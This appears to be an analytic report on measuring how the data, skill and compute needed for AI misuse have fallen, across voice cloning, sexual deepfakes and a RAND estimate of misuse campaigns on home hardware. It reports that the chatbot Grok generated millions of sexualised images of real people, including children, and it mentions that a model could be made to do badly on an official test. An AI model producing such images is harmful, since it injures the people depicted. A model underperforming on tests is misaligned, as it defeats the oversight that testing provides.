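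The same experiments measured how far other people's speech can make up for a short recording. Listeners rated the clones' similarity to the target at 2.23 out of 5 when the encoder was trained on about 1,200 speakers, and 3.03 when it was trained on 18,000. Both used a clip of about five seconds from the target, so the gain came from the encoder. Some of it may be due to the longer embeddings that the 18,000-speaker encoder also used.

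VALL-E converts the target's recording into a sequence of codes, 1,800 for three seconds, and continues the sequence much as a language model continues a text. It needs no separate encoder. Developers can also add cloning to a model built for another purpose. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports doing this to a video generator with one extra layer and a comparatively short period of further training. Building a cloning system may therefore take little extra work for anyone who already has a general audio model.

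### Ratings and similarity scores

These durations mean little without a measure of how good the clones were. The usual measure is the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings of clips on a scale from 1 to 5. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 for naturalness, against 4.58 for recordings of the real speaker. The clones that Arık and colleagues made from ten or fewer clips scored at most 3.16, against 4.66 for real speech. The two amounts of audio shouldn't be plotted on the same curve, because the drop from a day of audio to a few clips came with a large loss of quality.

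Opinion scores also depend on the test material. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 on sentences that shared patterns with its training text but 4.15 on news headlines. Panels can be small, as when six people judged how closely VALL-E's clones resembled their targets. Even two genuine recordings of one person don't get full marks for similarity. They averaged 4.29 to 4.67 in the Google and Microsoft tests, so a clone's score is useful only when compared with the score of real speech from the same test.

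Developers also report a similarity score that software computes. A speaker-verification network, of the kind a bank might use to recognise a caller, turns the clone and a real recording into embeddings a and b. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point the same way. The score is cheap and repeatable, but it has no natural pass mark. In tests on audiobook readers, VALL-E scored 0.58 and pairs of genuine recordings 0.75. On a collection of speakers with varied accents the same system scored 0.38 and genuine pairs 0.55. Genuine pairs rose to 0.62 when the reference clip grew from three seconds to ten, simply because a longer clip gives the network more to go on. Scores from different networks aren't comparable either, which is a reason to report several, as the developers of the video generator did with three.

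A clone can also score high and still be an obvious fake. Jia and colleagues found that their clones scored above 0.6 against the real speaker but above 0.7 against one another. A network given examples of both could separate the real voices from their clones with an error rate of under 3%. They concluded that nobody would confuse the clones with a real speaker. When the target is a voice-login system, the software's score is close to a direct measure of whether the attack works. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists spoofing such systems among the possible misuses of its model. To find out whether clones can be used to defraud people, researchers have to test them on human listeners.

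### Whether listeners accept a clone

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from each person's answers to two prompts. Clips in the study averaged 5.4 seconds, so the service probably worked from about ten seconds of speech per person.

In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. The median listener said "same person" for 100% of pairs of genuine clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs that matched a genuine clip with a clone, and 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. In a second experiment, 300 other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They were right about 67% of the real clips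 and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is much better evidence that listeners accept a cloned voice as the real person than a developer's rating is. It suggests that by 2024 an ordinary subscriber could make such a clone most of the time with seconds of audio. The listeners were comparing recordings of strangers, though. A relative who knows the voice might notice more, or might notice less during an alarming phone call. Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners gave the voices their full attention, which people on the phone often don't.

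A larger test shows how much such results depend on the choice of fakes. For *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (2024), Warren, Tucker and colleagues played each of 1,212 people 20 clips from one of three public collections. Three people judged each clip, and the majority verdict counted. Accuracy averaged 73% across the three collections.

| Collection | Real clips judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly | Overall, weighted by the collection's mix |
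|---|---|---|---|
| WaveFake (one speaker) | 77% | 62% | 64% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (many unfamiliar speakers) | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| FakeAVCeleb (celebrities) | 97% | 76% | 86% |

The most easily detected collection, FakeAVCeleb, used a single cloning tool based on the 2018 design by Jia and colleagues. Its voices were also familiar, which may have helped listeners. A test using only FakeAVCeleb would suggest that people can mostly protect themselves, nearly the opposite of what a test using only WaveFake would suggest. Listeners leaned towards answering "human" in all three collections. Warren and colleagues distinguish recognising that a familiar voice is wrong from recognising that an unknown voice is artificial. A call-centre worker usually faces only the second task.

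Forecasters need results from the same test at more than one date, and two studies come close to providing them. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) had 472 players label clips as real or fake in an online game. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated the game with the same interface, but with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems instead of 13. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that players hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious of everything.

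Their own numbers suggest that players also got worse at telling the two apart. A listener who merely becomes more suspicious calls more clips fake, which lowers accuracy on real speech and raises it on fakes. Here accuracy on fakes didn't rise. A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of fakes that listeners call fake, F the share of real clips they call fake, and z the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A value of zero means guessing. The pooled figures give about 1.21 for 2021 and 0.92 for 2026, a fall of about a quarter. For the commercial systems in the 2026 study, where players caught 61.3% of fakes, the value is about 0.65. The experiment by Barrington and colleagues gives 0.73. These are rough calculations from group averages. The mix of fakes changed between the two games, and if the real recordings in the later one were harder to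 recognise, part of the fall has nothing to do with cloning.

### What three seconds buys

The phrase "three-second cloning" describes what a system accepts as input. Several tests have used exactly three seconds of reference audio, with very different results:

| System | Speakers | Measure | Clone | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 | varied accents | listeners' similarity rating | 3.31 | 4.67 |
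| VALL-E, 2023 | varied accents | listeners' similarity rating | 3.81 | 4.29 |
| VALL-E, 2023 | audiobook readers | listeners' similarity rating | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| VALL-E, 2023 | varied accents | software score | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| VALL-E, 2023 | audiobook readers | software score | 0.58 | 0.75 |

In 2018, three seconds of speech was already enough to make an imperfect clone. The 2018 team tested clips of one to ten seconds, and the similarity rating stopped improving at about three seconds. Longer clips didn't help because the system represented each voice as a fixed list of 256 numbers, which can hold only a limited amount of detail. Between 2018 and 2023, the sample length stayed the same but the clones improved. For speakers with varied accents, the rating gap between clones and real recordings shrank by about two-thirds, from 1.36 points to 0.48. The raters were different people, so the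 exact fraction is unreliable, but the direction is clear. Tracking only the seconds of audio needed would miss this improvement.

Newer systems can use clips longer than three seconds, and score higher with them. VALL-E's software score on the accented speakers rose from 0.38 to 0.48 when the clip grew from three seconds to ten, a larger rise than genuine recordings showed. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish system, gives scores of 0.56 for five seconds and 0.64 to 0.67 for 20 to 30 seconds, in a test on only four speakers. The system accepts three-second clips, but its developers recommend 20 to 30 seconds. Clips of a minute or more made its speech unintelligible.

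The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an "instant" mode, which uses only a reference clip, and a "professional" mode, which fine-tunes the model on more of the speaker's recordings to get a closer match. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones can sound as real as human voices, but they made each clone from about four minutes of speech. That is about 80 times as much audio as a three-second clip, so the study doesn't show that three seconds is enough to reach this realism. The researchers also removed background noise and breaths from both the clones and the human recordings, which took away some of the cues that listeners use.

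Developers also choose the speakers, the sentences and the standard of success for the results they announce. *VALL-E 2* (2024) announced "human parity" for cloning from a short sample. Its predecessor had already matched real recordings for naturalness on one set of speakers, but fell short of them on similarity. In the 2026 listening game, players still caught 66% of fakes from VALL-E's family of systems. The parity claim and the detection rate can both be correct because the tests measured different things. Developers' demonstrations therefore can't provide the fixed outcome needed to measure a trend.

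### When sample length stops being informative

Extrapolating a trend gives wrong predictions when an input nears its floor. From December 2017 to January 2023, the advertised amount of speech needed to clone a voice fell from 24.6 hours to three seconds, or about 7.6-fold a year. In January 2026 it was still three seconds, whereas extending that rate would have predicted seven milliseconds, too short to hold a single vowel. Nearly all of the fall took place in the first six months, when researchers switched from training models on one voice at a time to training them on many, and the rate before or after that switch is of little use for predicting the next decade.

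The sample length mattered for misuse mainly because it determined who could be a victim. Few people besides professional readers and broadcasters had the 20 hours of recorded speech that cloning once required, but now that it takes only seconds, nearly anyone who has posted a video or left a voicemail can be cloned. A further fall from three seconds to one would add almost nobody. The longer requirement never protected well-known people, since hours of their speech are public.

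Recording quality still matters even when a longer recording no longer helps. When background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speaker, Alania-2 skipped 29% to 49% of the words it was supposed to say. Choosing the cleanest 20 seconds of a long recording gave better clones than taking the first 20. A forecaster could therefore fix the sample at, say, five seconds of ordinary phone audio and track how often listeners accept the clone.

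The price of cloning is now more informative than the amount of speech needed, and it is already low. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the man who made the audio was paid $150 and used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. The consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million, and the company that carried them was fined $1 million. The clone was such a small part of the operation's cost that making it free would hardly have changed the budget.

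Progress in voice cloning needs to be tracked separately for each language and accent. VALL-E was trained on English audiobooks, which its developers partly blamed for its weaker results on accented speakers. Qwen3-TTS covers ten languages and can use a voice recorded in one to produce speech in another. If a victim speaks a language with little recorded speech, the first good clone may come years later than in English, however short a sample it needs.

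Requirements probably have furthest to fall for live conversation. A recorded message needs only a good clip, while a phone call needs replies without a noticeable pause. The smaller Qwen3-TTS model starts speaking 97 milliseconds after it receives text, or 299 milliseconds when it serves six users at once, but composing that text adds further delay. A longer exchange also gives the listener more to judge. Barrington and colleagues found that people identified longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. How long a clone can keep up a conversation before listeners notice would make a good fixed outcome, because it still has room to grow.

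Reported fraud is the measure closest to actual harm, and the hardest to interpret. The number of complaints depends on the technology, but also on how many criminals try, how many people they reach and whether victims report their losses. A victim who never suspects a clone won't report one, so better clones can lower the count. As people grow more suspicious, they may also blame AI for fraud carried out by human impersonators, which would raise the count. Case files that record the language, the length of the call and whether the caller replied in real time would be more useful than totals.

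## Face swaps and sexual deepfakes: how many photographs and how much skill

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit account that in 2017 popularised software for putting one person's face onto another's in a video. People soon used such software to place celebrities in pornography. The early programs needed hundreds of images of the victim and hours of training. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that commercial websites now make realistic nude pictures from one ordinary portrait and ask a new user only for an email address. The number of photographs needed fell to its minimum early, as did the length of a voice sample, and later changes mostly reduced the skill needed and made the tools easier to access.

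### From hundreds of frames to one photograph

*FakeTracer* (2023) describes the 2017 design, which is trained on two people's faces together. A shared network reduces a picture of either face to a compact description of its pose and expression, and a separate network for each person redraws that person's face from the description. The trained networks don't work for other pairs of people, so every new victim requires new training.

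In *DeepFakes*, Korshunov and Marcel (2018) measured the data and computing time needed to swap faces between 16 pairs of people, chosen because they looked alike. A model that drew faces 64 pixels wide used about 200 frames of each person and four hours on an NVIDIA P40, a datacentre GPU. Doubling the width took about 400 frames and 12 hours. Both sets of frames came from only about 50 seconds of video per person, sampled at four frames a second for the smaller set and eight for the larger. The footage was good, with people facing the camera in a controlled setting, but anyone who had been filmed this way for a minute could already be targeted.

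Better fakes needed more images. *Using GANs to Synthesise Minimum Training Data for Deepfake Generation* (2020) gives 500 images as a low figure, suited to faces that show little emotion, and many thousands for the best results. Training times also varied widely. *OGAN* (2020) puts them at several days on high-end GPUs, while *DeepFaceLab* (2020) reports stopping after an average of three hours on one consumer graphics card, with faces only 96 pixels wide. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) describes the largest sample, 6,683 models of this kind trained in 18 GPU-years, or about one GPU-day each. Training a model for every pair among the first 857 subjects would have taken almost 1,000 GPU-years. The project also used newer methods that needed only a little tuning for each person.

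One of those methods came from Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*. They first trained a system on videos of many people and then adapted it to a new face with between one and 32 pictures. To test it, they showed viewers three pictures of the same person, one of them fake, and asked which it was. With 32 pictures and about four and a half minutes of tuning, viewers found the fake 33% of the time, exactly what guessing would give. With a single picture they found it 46% of the time, or 43% with a variant that skips the tuning and takes a fraction of a second. If viewers guess whenever they notice nothing, and p is the share of correct answers, the share of fakes they really notice is

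d = (p − 1/3) / (2/3)

which gives about 19% for the first one-picture version and 15% for the second.

Zakharov and colleagues used the same type of GPU as Korshunov and Marcel but cut the time per person from 12 hours to under five minutes, a factor of 160, within about six months. The outcomes differ, though, because the 2019 test used small still images and each fake reproduced a pose from the victim's own footage. When someone else's movements drove the face, the fake looked noticeably less like the victim, and the system could not control where the eyes looked.

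The experiment also shows that data from other people can substitute for data from the victim. When the system was trained on a smaller video collection, its fakes were spotted 62% of the time with one picture of the victim and 61% with 32, so extra pictures hardly helped. When it was trained on a collection about ten times as large, its fakes were spotted 46% of the time with one picture and 33% with 32. The comparison is loose because the test pictures came from different collections, but the pattern matches what happened with voices.

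*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted a general image generator to a particular subject, so that it could draw that subject in any scene a user described. This took three to five photographs and about five minutes on one NVIDIA A100. An earlier technique for adapting a face generator to one person had needed around 100 photographs. But the *DreamBooth* test set contained 21 objects and nine live subjects or pets, and no people. The often-repeated figure of three to five photographs is therefore not a measurement of how many it takes to imitate a person, whose face viewers judge far more strictly than an object.

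By December 2023, *DreamTuner* (2023) needed only one image, although some extra tuning still improved the likeness. A survey, *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), covers methods that skip tuning. Face swapping stopped needing tuning earlier. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) describes methods that swap any two faces without retraining, and commercial apps that already let people with no technical knowledge swap faces.

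| Date | Source | Images of the person | Work for each new person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Korshunov and Marcel | about 200 | 4 hours, datacentre GPU | 64-pixel face in an existing video |
| 2018 | Korshunov and Marcel | about 400 | 12 hours, same GPU | 128-pixel face in an existing video |
| 2019 | Zakharov and colleagues | 32 | 4.5 minutes, same GPU | small moving head |
| 2019 | Zakharov and colleagues | 1 | under a second, same GPU | the same, less convincing |
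| 2022 | Ruiz and colleagues | 3 to 5 | 5 minutes, newer GPU | new pictures of objects and pets |
| 2023 | *DreamTuner* | 1 | optional tuning | new pictures of a subject |
| 2026 | Köver | 1 | none | nude picture from a website |

The rows show that one picture was enough to make at least one kind of fake by 2019, and that the work done for each victim kept shrinking afterwards. They don't form a single trend, because the result differs from row to row.

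### What viewers have to believe

Deepfake researchers usually study whether people can spot fakes. In a 2023 test by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, people sorting real faces from generated ones were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because the test used an older type of generator. The generated faces also weren't of real people, so the result doesn't show how well people recognise a fake of someone they know.

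For sexual images, it is better to hold fixed whether people recognise the victim than whether they can detect the fake. A fraudster using a cloned voice fails if the listener realises it is fake, but a sexual picture of a real person can humiliate her even when everyone knows that software made it. Systems can make the victim recognisable before they can deceive viewers, so a forecaster who waits for detection rates to fall to chance will date the harm too late.

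### Ready-made models of real people

Adapting an image generator to a particular person can produce a small file that others can download. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such files on Civitai, a site where people share image models. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a company released Flux, a better open-weight generator that was also cheap to adapt. By December, they had reached almost 2,400 a month.

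In a second part of the study, the researchers hand-labelled 15,349 of the more widely used variants of two popular model families, from Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those were women. Some targets were not very famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The counts could be too high or too low. Uploaders choose the tags, and private collections aren't included. Download counts don't measure how many pictures were made or how many people were victims. Few of the models had an openly sexual tag (77 had "nude"), but 14.5% had "sexy", and Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid more explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description.

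Hawkins and colleagues report that a deepfake model can be made with as few as 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. They took these figures from model descriptions and tutorials, including a video advertising how quick the process was, and did not check them. Some of the most popular models cited around 200 photographs. The researchers conclude that a consumer-grade laptop is enough, which is doubtful, since 24 gigabytes was the memory of a top-end desktop card at the time. The figure of 20 photographs is higher than the three to five of 2022 because hobbyists wanted a reliable human likeness, which is harder to produce than a recognisable toy.

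Most users did not need to collect photographs of the victim or train a model, because they could download a file that someone else had made. Each file was downloaded about 430 times on average. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded any of the files, and one of them had uploaded 975.

### Grok and the fall in access costs

Running a downloaded model still takes a suitable computer and some patience. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that publishing a fake used to require: getting a capable tool, getting images of the target, generating the fake in private and finding somewhere to post it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, combined these steps. From December 2025 it could edit photographs already on X, Musk's social network, and it posted the results there publicly.

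Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. This 14-fold rise followed publicity rather than any known technical advance. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

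Estimates of how many of the 4.4 million images were sexual differ widely. Conger and colleagues ran two AI classifiers over 525,000 of them, checked a selection by eye, and estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65%, or three million, from a random sample of 20,000, using a broader definition that included men, children and anyone in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not examine the requests, so its total includes pictures of people who don't exist. TechSpot reported a third estimate, 85%.

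The group's estimate of more than 23,000 images of children in 11 days is based on 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which is large even at the low end, and any classification errors would add to the uncertainty.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January and within about a week barred Grok's account on the platform from showing real people in revealing clothes. Fontana and colleagues sampled two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok produced an image in about 50,000 of them, and in roughly 3% of those it fulfilled a request for a non-consensual intimate picture. The drop from 41% or 65% must come partly from the restrictions and partly from a narrower definition, which required a real target and an explicit request. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, which is consistent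 with Grok needing only a posted picture of the target.

Skilled users could already do everything with open models that Grok let them do. Grok made a difference to people who would never have looked for a tool, and there were apparently a great many of them. A data series that tracked only the number of photographs and the training time needed would show no change in January 2026.

### Why incident counts are hard to read

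Counts of sexual deepfakes have the same weaknesses as complaints about voice-clone fraud, and they also depend heavily on what counts as one incident. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats the whole Grok episode as a single case, with the same weight as one forged picture in one school. The entry also describes all three million images as non-consensual, which nobody had established.

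Counts of people targeted by sexual deepfakes can differ severalfold depending on the definition used. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but manipulated images were online for only eight. Many of the others appeared on pages that showed their biography next to a link to a generating tool, or in search records of pages that might have since disappeared or never held such an image. Both figures measure something real, but comparing a narrow count from one year with a broad count from the next could show a surge that had not happened.

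Bodies that deal with child sexual abuse material, such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, count what their analysts find and confirm. Their totals grow when analysts search harder, but can miss convincing fakes, which an analyst may file as photographs. In police records, offences start from zero when a country makes the act a crime, then climb even if the behaviour becomes no more common. Surveys don't rely on police records, but they can count the same incident many times. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, but one picture in a large school can produce hundreds of such answers.

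Trends within one source are still useful if the definition and level of effort stay the same. They show how much harm is occurring, which can't be determined from the data, compute and skill required alone, but they are poor evidence of how quickly those requirements are falling.

### Why guarding photographs no longer protects people

When a fake took hundreds of photographs, limiting the number available gave some protection to people who were not public figures. Researchers also tried altering the photographs themselves. *OGAN* makes invisible changes so that a face-swap program trained on the photographs works badly, and *FakeTracer* adds marks that training carries over into the fake, where a detector can find them. Both depend on the misuser training a model on the altered photographs, so they are not designed to work against a system that uses a single photograph without training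 on it.

Somebody could design a mark that confuses such systems when they process a picture, but it would have to work on every new model, including those released after the picture went online, and it would have to be on every picture. Protecting most of a person's photographs could be enough if a system needed several hundred of them, but if it needs only one, a single unprotected picture defeats the scheme. For most people, a classmate or an employer has already published one.

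### Controls on services and the EU ban

The remaining controls are on the tools and the routes by which people find them. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Nobody may sell, deploy or use these systems in the EU, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, 2026). Köver explains that the ban also covers general image generators and chatbots unless they have adequate safeguards. Anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it.

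The first results of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers were poor. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reported with Benjamin Shultz that nine of the biggest sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) puts the leading sites' traffic at more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026), the two researchers tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman who doesn't exist. Eight removed clothing, six of them completely and for free, and the only safeguard was a tick-box confirming consent. A few days are too short to judge a law that national authorities have to enforce, but repeating the test each quarter would directly measure an unskilled user's access.

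Earlier attempts at control have had mixed results. X's restrictions sharply reduced the number of images Grok produced, because one company ran the only copy. Civitai, working with a child-safety organisation, blocked 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse imagery. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed for photorealistic depictions of minors, though tens of thousands of models of adults stayed up. Both cases suggest that hosts can do a lot when they choose to. By contrast, Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums in which activity did not fall after the United States introduced a law against such images. They also cite an audit of X, from before the Grok episode, in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly.

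Small offshore sites have less to lose than X, so much of the pressure has to fall on the companies those sites depend on. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks. Shultz and colleagues also want to impose duties on payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. App stores have leverage even over large firms. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over the sexual images.

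None of this affects a person who runs an open-weight model at home. The law forbids that use too, but nobody can see it until a picture circulates. Even if the ban worked against every website, one photograph would still be enough, though the misuser would need a capable computer, a downloaded model and the willingness to learn how to use it. Those requirements would stop few determined stalkers, but they might stop schoolchildren acting on impulse and many of the people who joined in on X in January.

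## The RAND estimate of misuse campaigns on consumer hardware

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the American policy research institute RAND, estimated how powerful a computer someone would need to carry out four kinds of misuse at home with a downloaded model: targeted phishing, political bots, fake nude images and voice-clone calls. Puri concluded that nearly all of this misuse could run on consumer hardware, and argues that rules based on compute therefore leave a gap. The paper includes enough of its inputs for a reader to check the arithmetic.

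### The size of model needed for a given score

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so a smaller model needs less computation as well as less memory. Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri found the 25th-percentile size of all the models that had by then beaten a given score, meaning that a quarter of them were that size or smaller. Puri then fitted an exponential curve to these sizes. On this curve, the size needed for a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, halving about every three and a half months.

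The trend uses the 25th percentile rather than the minimum, which is the actual input requirement. This keeps a single mislabelled upload from distorting the trend, but it also makes the trend depend on what people choose to upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one small model, the percentile falls even though the smallest model that reaches the score has not changed.

Scores that Epoch AI collected in August 2025 allow a rough check of how quickly the minimum model size for a given score falls. The smallest listed model with at least 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, had 33 billion parameters in January 2025 and 4.2 billion in August, an eightfold fall in under seven months. Over the same months, the minimum size for at least 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, fell only from 15 billion to 8.2 billion. The 4.2-billion-parameter model, made by Tencent,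 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond against 60% for Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 52% against 77% on MMLU-Pro. Because small models can match large ones on one test and fall far short on another, a rate taken from one test is weak evidence of the rate for an untested harmful task.

Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to benchmarks. The leaderboard's best model averaged 52%, so the trend covers only modest abilities, and the curve for a score of 50% is probably based on few models. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the tenfold fall covers a year that ended around then.

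### From a campaign to a computing speed

For the second step, Puri chose a historical case of each kind of misuse, to avoid picking an arbitrary scale, and listed the content an AI system would have to generate to repeat it.

| Campaign | Model for the scale | Content | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | fraud against Ubiquiti, 2015, over $46 million lost | 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
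| Political bots | 13,000 accounts posting about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nudes | DeepNude, a 2019 program | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
| Voice-clone call | phone scams reported in 2023 | one spoken reply of 10 to 30 tokens | 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri then ran small open models for text, images, speech and transcription on an NVIDIA V100, a datacentre chip from 2017, and measured how many operations and how much memory traffic each piece of content took. The speed a campaign needs is

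speed = (text + images + speech + transcription) / T

where each term is the total work of that kind and T is the time allowed. Because the historical cases don't settle details such as the length of an email or the size of the model, a Monte Carlo simulation drew each quantity at random from a range, over and over. Puri took the middle 95% of the results and then widened them tenfold in each direction, to allow for extra work such as researching a victim and for more efficient software.

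Most of the resulting ranges were within the limits of a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. American export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s, which Puri priced at a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the upper bound for every campaign.

The bot campaign's compute is easy to check by hand. At the low end, a model with two billion parameters writes 2.5 million tokens, which takes 10^16 FLOP. At the high end, a model with 30 billion parameters writes ten million tokens, which takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP. Spread over 15 days, the larger figure is about half a trillion operations a second, or 3% of what a V100 can do at its ordinary 32-bit rate. Reading a prompt before each post could raise the compute up to fourfold, but the conclusion would still hold for this campaign by a wide margin.

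The phone call is the most demanding case, because the reply has to come within a second or two and the chip has to read the whole model from memory for every token. At half precision, the format Puri used, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes. Generating 30 tokens in one second would mean reading 1,800 gigabytes a second, about twice what a V100 can manage. The model also wouldn't fit in a V100's memory, which is at most 32 gigabytes. Puri compared memory speed but not capacity. Storing each parameter in about four bits instead of 16 would solve both problems, usually with some loss of quality, but nobody has shown that a compressed model of this size can sustain a convincing fraud.

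A model that reasons at length before answering would also use more compute. Epoch AI notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, 200 times the length of the longest post in the simulation. A political post doesn't need that much reasoning, but Puri's tenfold allowance would be too small for a task that does.

### Overlap with legitimate work

If a few old chips are enough, a government might respond by lowering the amount of compute people can use without scrutiny. To test this response, Puri estimated the compute for five legitimate workloads and reports that each needs more than any of the campaigns, but the figures don't fully support that. The last row of this table comes from the calculation above.

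| Workload | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person firm's email for phishing, 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Political bot campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |

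In the paper's estimates, the call centre and the email filter need less compute than the bots, but part of the gap comes from an error in the email figure. A thousand employees with a hundred emails each, at a hundred tokens per email, make ten million tokens, but the paper gives 800,000. With the correct total, email screening needs about 10^16 FLOP, the same as the smallest version of the bot campaign. Harmful and legitimate uses therefore overlap in the compute they need, which is a weaker claim than the one Puri makes.

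The overlap is enough for the policy argument, because an observer can't tell from the amount of compute whether a person is writing propaganda or folding proteins. A limit of 10^16 FLOP, low enough to cover the smallest bot campaign, would also cover the self-driving car, the protein research and the advertising system. A gaming card running at 10^13 operations a second would reach that limit in about 17 minutes, so enforcing it would mean supervising ordinary home computers.

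Puri also writes that the compute used in the protein experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. These pieces are probably tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a two-billion-parameter model can generate 250 million tokens with 10^18 FLOP, enough for a few million short posts.

Puri considers four alternatives to compute limits: testing models for dangerous abilities, using AI for defence, building filters and watermarks into models, and making institutions and the public harder to fool. None looks easy. For example, developers could make a model do badly on an official test, and a filter could not easily distinguish a phone fraud script from an honest telemarketing script.

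### Generating content and causing harm

All four estimates assume that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough. Puri says this is not fully proven, and supports it partly with studies of how well people detect synthetic faces and voices. For text, the most direct evidence is an experiment in which open models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The evidence for phishing is less direct. Researchers found that phishing emails written by Claude 3.5 worked as well as those by human experts, and open models of about 30 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking where users vote for the better of two answers. But users' preference for a model's chat answers doesn't show that it can deceive the target of a phishing email. Repeating the phishing experiment with a small open model would settle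 whether it can.

A campaign also needs more than content. The Ubiquiti fraud depended on impersonating employees, and Puri's simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, which may well be harder to get than the text. The bots needed 13,000 accounts that the platform had not removed. DeepNude's scale is based on its 95,000 downloads in a week, which measure users rather than images or victims. The estimates show that generating the content is no longer an obstacle, but they do not show how many people can meet a campaign's other requirements.

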